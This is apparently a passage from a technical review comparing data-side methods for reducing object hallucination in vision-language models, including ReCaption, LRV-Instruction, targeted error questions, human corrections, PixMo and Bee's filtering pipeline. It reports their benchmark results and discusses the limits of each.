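*Mitigating Fine-Grained Hallucination by Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models with Caption Rewrites* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces ReCaption, a method that keeps longer captions but rewords them. It starts with 500 of MiniGPT-4's 3,500 training descriptions. ChatGPT extracts the nouns, verbs and adjectives from each, then writes five new captions that contain those words. The student trains on the new captions after its usual instruction tuning.

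ChatGPT never gets the image, so it can't remove false details by checking the caption against the image, and it can add new ones. One of the paper's original captions describes two ducks flying in opposite directions. A rewritten version keeps the word "ducks" but changes the pair to "a flock of ducks".

Even so, all four students' accuracy on POPE rose, by 2.4 to 12.4 percentage points. Before the extra training, LLaVA answered "yes" to every question. Afterwards, it correctly rejected about 31% of the absent objects but missed about 7% of those present. Accuracy also rose by 6.7 to 18.3 points on 200 yes-or-no questions that Wang, He and colleagues wrote about attributes, behaviour and several objects at once.

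A possible explanation is that the five captions for an image share their keywords but differ in other details. A detail that ChatGPT adds to one caption is unlikely to appear in the other four, so the student learns it less well than the keywords. A false keyword, however, appears in all five. MiniGPT-4 improved only slightly when ChatGPT rewrote the captions without keywords, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gains.

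Wang, He and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords loses the relations between them. They don't report how often the students invented objects in long descriptions, or whether those descriptions became shorter.

### Questions whose right answer is "no"

Neither method deals directly with the lack of negative examples in the LLaVA data. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, had the text-only GPT-4 write LRV-Instruction, a set of 400,000 examples that includes many questions and requests with false premises. There are three kinds:

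- Something that isn't in the image, such as a hot air balloon.
- Something that is in the image but has the wrong attributes, such as a woman described as wearing the wrong clothes.
- A false fact, such as a wrong name or event in a question about a news photograph.

For most images, GPT-4 received labelled boxes and captions of about 21 regions from Visual Genome, which gave it much more information than COCO's five captions. Answers had to be under 30 words, to limit invented detail. Liu, Lin and colleagues also removed questions about facial expressions, because the region captions don't cover them.

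Ten annotators checked 500 examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about 60,000 answers are unacceptable. Some of these may wrongly deny that an object is present, since an object missing from the region captions may still be in the image. For example, GPT-4 suggested birds in the sky as a plausible but "nonexistent" element, and an annotator writing the captions could easily leave out small birds.

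Liu, Lin and colleagues then replaced the LLaVA data in mPLUG-Owl's training mixture with LRV-Instruction. On the MME benchmark, accuracy rose from 55% to 78% on questions whose answer was "no" and from 62% to 69% on those whose answer was "yes". Because accuracy rose on both, the student had not simply switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no".

A poor mixture of true and false premises in the training data could lower a student's accuracy. When Liu, Lin and colleagues varied the proportions, a student trained only on true premises got fewer than 10% of the false-premise questions right. A student trained on equal numbers of both kinds got more than 80% of those questions right, along with 92% of the true-premise questions. A student trained only on false premises got 10% of the true-premise questions right.

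On POPE, the new mPLUG-Owl scored 86% when the absent objects were chosen at random but only 65% on the adversarial version. It had learned to reject unlikely objects much better than absent objects that usually belong in the scene.

### Did shorter answers produce the gain?

Yu, Yao and colleagues object that LRV-Instruction reduces hallucination by limiting the length of answers, which doesn't solve the underlying problem and makes the answers less useful. They compare a model trained on LRV-Instruction with the original LLaVA. The first four rows show error rates (lower is better), and the last two show scores from GPT-4 (higher is better).

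| Measure | LLaVA | LRV model |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with an invented object | 63.0% | 32.3% |
| Invented objects, as a share of those mentioned | 29.5% | 22.3% |
| Answers with any error, according to people | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Answers with a position error, according to people | 21.2% | 11.6% |
| Detailed description | 74.3 | 47.3 |
| Conversation | 85.4 | 61.7 |

The share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell by half, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell by only a quarter, as we would expect if the LRV model named fewer objects in each description. When people judged the answers and counted every type of error, the LRV model did no better than LLaVA.

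The two models differ in more than their instruction data, so this isn't a controlled test, but it supports the objection for long descriptions. The objection can't explain the gains on POPE and MME, which need only a "yes" or "no". False-premise questions probably teach a student to reject false premises, but this seems to carry over poorly to descriptions. In Gou and colleagues' experiment, planted errors likewise stayed mainly within one type of answer.

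### Questions fitted to one student's errors

Hu and colleagues had a different criticism, that one shared set of false premises can't suit all students because they invent different objects. They compared the absent objects that GPT-4 mentioned most often in LRV-Instruction with the objects that two students invented most often for the same images. Four of GPT-4's top ten were also in MiniGPT-4's top ten, but only one was in mPLUG-Owl's. For an indoor scene, GPT-4 wrote a question about a giraffe, which a student would be unlikely to invent there.

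Their alternative is to diagnose each student's errors first:

1. The student describes 2,000 COCO images in detail.
2. GPT-3.5 lists the objects in each description, with their attributes and number.
3. The detector GroundingDINO looks for each object in the image. If it finds none, the object counts as hallucinated.
4. A program fills in templates, such as "Is there a car in the image?", with the answer "yes" for objects that the detector found and "no" for those it didn't.

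Other templates cover attributes, positions and relations. This produced 79,000 examples for MiniGPT-4 and 58,000 for mPLUG-Owl. The table gives accuracy on POPE:

| Student | Extra training data | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | None | 55.2% | 51.7% | 51.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | LRV-Instruction | 73.4% | 68.7% | 66.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Targeted questions | 78.0% | 75.9% | 73.5% |
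| mPLUG-Owl | None | 62.6% | 58.0% | 54.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl | LRV-Instruction | 68.5% | 66.1% | 61.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Targeted questions | 71.3% | 66.6% | 63.0% |

Targeted questions worked better for both students, though for mPLUG-Owl the advantage over LRV-Instruction was small. LRV-Instruction helped mPLUG-Owl much less here than in the paper that introduced the dataset, where an mPLUG-Owl student reached 86% on the random version. The two groups may have trained the model differently.

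Hu and colleagues also compared the methods using 2,000 examples each about the same images. MiniGPT-4 again did better when trained on the targeted questions. Differences in the images or the amount of data can't explain this result, but the format of the questions could, because their template for objects is almost identical to POPE's question, while LRV-Instruction uses varied wording. A better test of targeting would train each student on questions made from the other student's errors.

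The method also has drawbacks. If GroundingDINO misses a small object that the student correctly described, the new data trains the student to deny that the object is there. On VHTest, a benchmark of generated images, mPLUG-Owl's average accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.2%, but its counting accuracy fell from 44.7% to 33.3%. MiniGPT-4 got worse at judging orientation. These benchmarks also don't measure whether either student invented fewer objects in its own descriptions, which is where Hu and colleagues had found the errors.

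### Having people correct the student

Yu, Yao and colleagues also started from the student's own text, but had people correct it. The student was Muffin, which has a 13-billion-parameter language model. Annotators replaced the false parts of 1,400 of its answers, making about 2.7 corrections per answer. Of these corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

Each original answer and its corrected version form a pair, and training makes the corrected one more probable relative to the original. The two versions share most of their wording, so the student can learn little from a difference in length or tone. To focus training on the corrections, Yu, Yao and colleagues give corrected tokens five times the weight of unchanged ones. If $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens in an answer and $y_c$ the set of corrected ones, the answer's score is

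$$\frac{1}{|y_u| + 5\,|y_c|}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \ln p(y_i) + 5\sum_{y_i \in y_c} \ln p(y_i)\right],$$

where $p(y_i)$ is the probability of token $y_i$ given the image, the request and the tokens before it. In an answer with 50 unchanged tokens and 10 corrected ones, the corrected tokens therefore make up half of the total weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps longer answers from getting an advantage.

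People found an error in 74.7% of Muffin's answers before this training and in 55.5% afterwards. The share of detailed descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 24.5% to 7.5%. This last drop is much larger than the difference between LLaVA and the LRV model, so brevity alone can't explain it. The student's score for detailed description fell only from 79.7 to 75.3.

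Part of the improvement came from VQAv2, a dataset of short human-written answers that the training included alongside the corrections. VQAv2 alone lowered the share of answers with any error to 65.1%, half of the total drop, but it did not change the share with an object error. The corrections helped another student less. When Yu, Yao and colleagues trained LLaVA on them, its hallucination rate fell by only about 6% in relative terms. The annotators had corrected Muffin's text, not LLaVA's, so this result fits Hu and colleagues' view that students need data about their own errors.

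Yu, Yao and colleagues point out that random cropping can also introduce false statements into the data. Many developers crop training images this way to make a student more robust, but if the crop removes a dog that the text mentions, a true description becomes false. When the team added cropping to their own method, the share of answers with errors rose from 55.5% to 59.6%. That is only six more answers with errors on 146 test requests, but avoiding the problem takes no extra work.

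### People's spoken descriptions

The Allen Institute for AI went further and built a dataset, PixMo, without a vision-capable teacher. Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Molmo and PixMo*, along with the Molmo models trained on it. To create the captions, annotators described about 712,000 images aloud for 60 to 90 seconds each. People say more in a minute than they would usually type, and the recordings are evidence that they didn't paste in a model's text. The finished captions are around 200 words long.

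A program transcribed the speech, and a text-only language model rewrote the transcript as coherent prose. That model could still introduce mistakes, but it worked from a long account by someone who had seen the image, so it had to guess much less than GPT-4 did with five short captions.

A search found no published figure for the captions' cost. With one recording per image, the speech alone would take 12,000 to 18,000 hours. By comparison, Share-Captioner wrote 1.2 million captions in about 44 days on one graphics processor.

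According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the largest Molmo model performed about as well as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet across 11 benchmarks and 325,000 comparisons by people. A student evidently didn't need captions from a proprietary vision-language model to compete with the leading models of 2024. But these results don't show how much PixMo reduced hallucination, because no version of Molmo was trained on a teacher's captions of the same images.

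Molmo's successor relies more on models. *Molmo2* (2026), by Clark, Zhang and colleagues, extended the approach to video by having annotators describe 104,000 videos aloud. The original Molmo then captioned individual frames to add small details the annotators had left out, and a language model merged these captions with the human ones. The merged captions average 924 words per video, but some of that text comes from a model that can misread an image.

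People wrote another 140,000 questions about videos, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the answers from captions written by an early version of Molmo2, without seeing the videos. Annotators then accepted each answer or had Claude revise it. The LLaVA data lacked this human check, although an annotator might accept a plausible draft without noticing a small mistake. A language model wrote a further 1.3 million question-answer pairs from machine-written captions and, for some pairs, a transcript of the speech as well.

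Clark and colleagues describe their data as free of closed vision-language models, which is accurate in that no such model processed the videos. The description doesn't mean that people wrote all the text or checked every statement.

### Cleaning millions of examples

Few developers can pay people to describe hundreds of thousands of images, so most large open datasets reuse older text and have models clean it. *Bee* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collected about 24 million examples and reduced them to 15 million. Its sources include PixMo but also data written by GPT-4 and GPT-4V, such as 471,000 examples listed under LLaVA-Instruct and 721,000 from ALLaVA.

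The cleaning has several steps, which test different things:

| Step | What it tests | Does it check the answer against the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Whether another example has the same image and question | No |
| Format rules | Image size and shape, repeated text | No |
| Relevance filter by Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Whether the question makes sense for the image | No, only the question |
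| New answer by Qwen2.5-VL or a proprietary model | Nothing, but the model answers again from the image | Indirectly |
| Final comparison by Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Whether the new conclusion matches the old answer | Indirectly |

The relevance filter would remove a request to solve a mathematical function if the picture contains only oranges, but it would keep a sensible question about the oranges even if the answer gave the wrong number of oranges.

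The last two steps offer some protection, because a fact is more likely to be true if the old answer and a new one written from the image agree on it. But for descriptions and other open-ended answers, the two texts only have to be similar in theme and meaning, so an invented detail can easily pass. For reasoning steps, the comparison is another filter that checks only the answer.

The comparison can even preserve an error in the original data, because a new answer is kept only if it matches the original one. Suppose a photograph shows three bags but the original answer is four. If Qwen's answer is three, it fails the comparison, and the example goes to a stronger model. If that model's answer is also three, Zhang, Ni and colleagues discard the example.

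The filters for MMFineReason have similar limits, whereas Tencent's caption collection began with a smaller set that people had reviewed.

Zhang, Ni and colleagues trained one model on 1.2 million raw examples, a second on 960,000 cleaned examples with their original answers, and a third on the same 960,000 with new step-by-step answers. The second model did better than the first across their benchmarks, and the third did best, especially in reasoning. The process made the student more capable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing false statements.

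Their finished model, Bee-8B, has mixed results on hallucination. The table gives its scores before reinforcement learning, next to those of other open models. MathVista tests mathematics with images. Higher scores are better on every test in the table.

| Model | POPE | HallusionBench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 88.4 | 31.6 | 63.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 89.0 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4 | 52.9 | 68.2 |
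| Bee-8B | 84.0 | 59.8 | 78.6 |

Of these models, Bee-8B scored highest in mathematics and on HallusionBench but lowest on POPE, the most common test of object hallucination, which measures whether a model can tell if an object is present. Molmo, which was trained on descriptions from people, scored highest on POPE and lowest in mathematics. The data may not be the cause, because the models also have different language models and vision encoders, and POPE's labels contain errors. Still, Bee-8B's results show that a model trained on a large, carefully filtered dataset can reason well without improving on POPE.

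### Comparing the repairs

A fair comparison would train the same student on each version of the data, have it write descriptions of equal length, and count both the invented objects and the real ones it mentions. None of these studies does all of this. The table includes two repairs from earlier sections, HalluciDoctor's cleaning and the removal of details that the student can't make out. Percentages can't be compared between rows because they are shares of answers, sentences or statements, depending on the study.

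| Repair | What changes | Effect on hallucination | Loss of detail or ability | Matched for length? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP2QA | The teacher asks only what captions can answer | Answers with an invented object: 9%, compared with 76% for LLaVA data | Very short answers, no long descriptions | No |
| ReCaption | ChatGPT rewrites captions around keywords | POPE accuracy up 2 to 12 points | Relations and numbers can get lost | Only on yes-or-no questions |
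| LRV-Instruction | GPT-4 adds questions with false premises | POPE accuracy up 7 to 17 points on average in Hu's tests | Much less detailed descriptions | Only on yes-or-no questions |
| Targeted questions | Templates use the student's own errors | POPE accuracy up 9 to 23 points on average | Worse counting or orientation in some tests | Only on yes-or-no questions |
| Human corrections | People correct the student's answers | Answers with any error: from 74.7% to 55.5%, partly from added human question-answer data | Slightly lower score for detail | In the training pairs, but not in the tests |
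| PixMo | People describe the images aloud | Unknown, no controlled comparison | Thousands of hours of work | No |
| Bee | Models filter and rewrite old data | Unknown, no separate test of removing false statements | About 9 million examples removed | No |
| HalluciDoctor | Models delete claims they can't confirm | MiniGPT-4's sentences with a false object: from 35.0% to 19.6% | Some true details probably lost | Partly, with descriptions of similar length |
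| Removing details the student can't see | Gemini deletes them or makes them vaguer | LLaVA's false statements: 17.1%, compared with 33.4% for unedited captions | Descriptions half as long, with a third fewer reference details | Partly, since simply cutting sentences worked less well |
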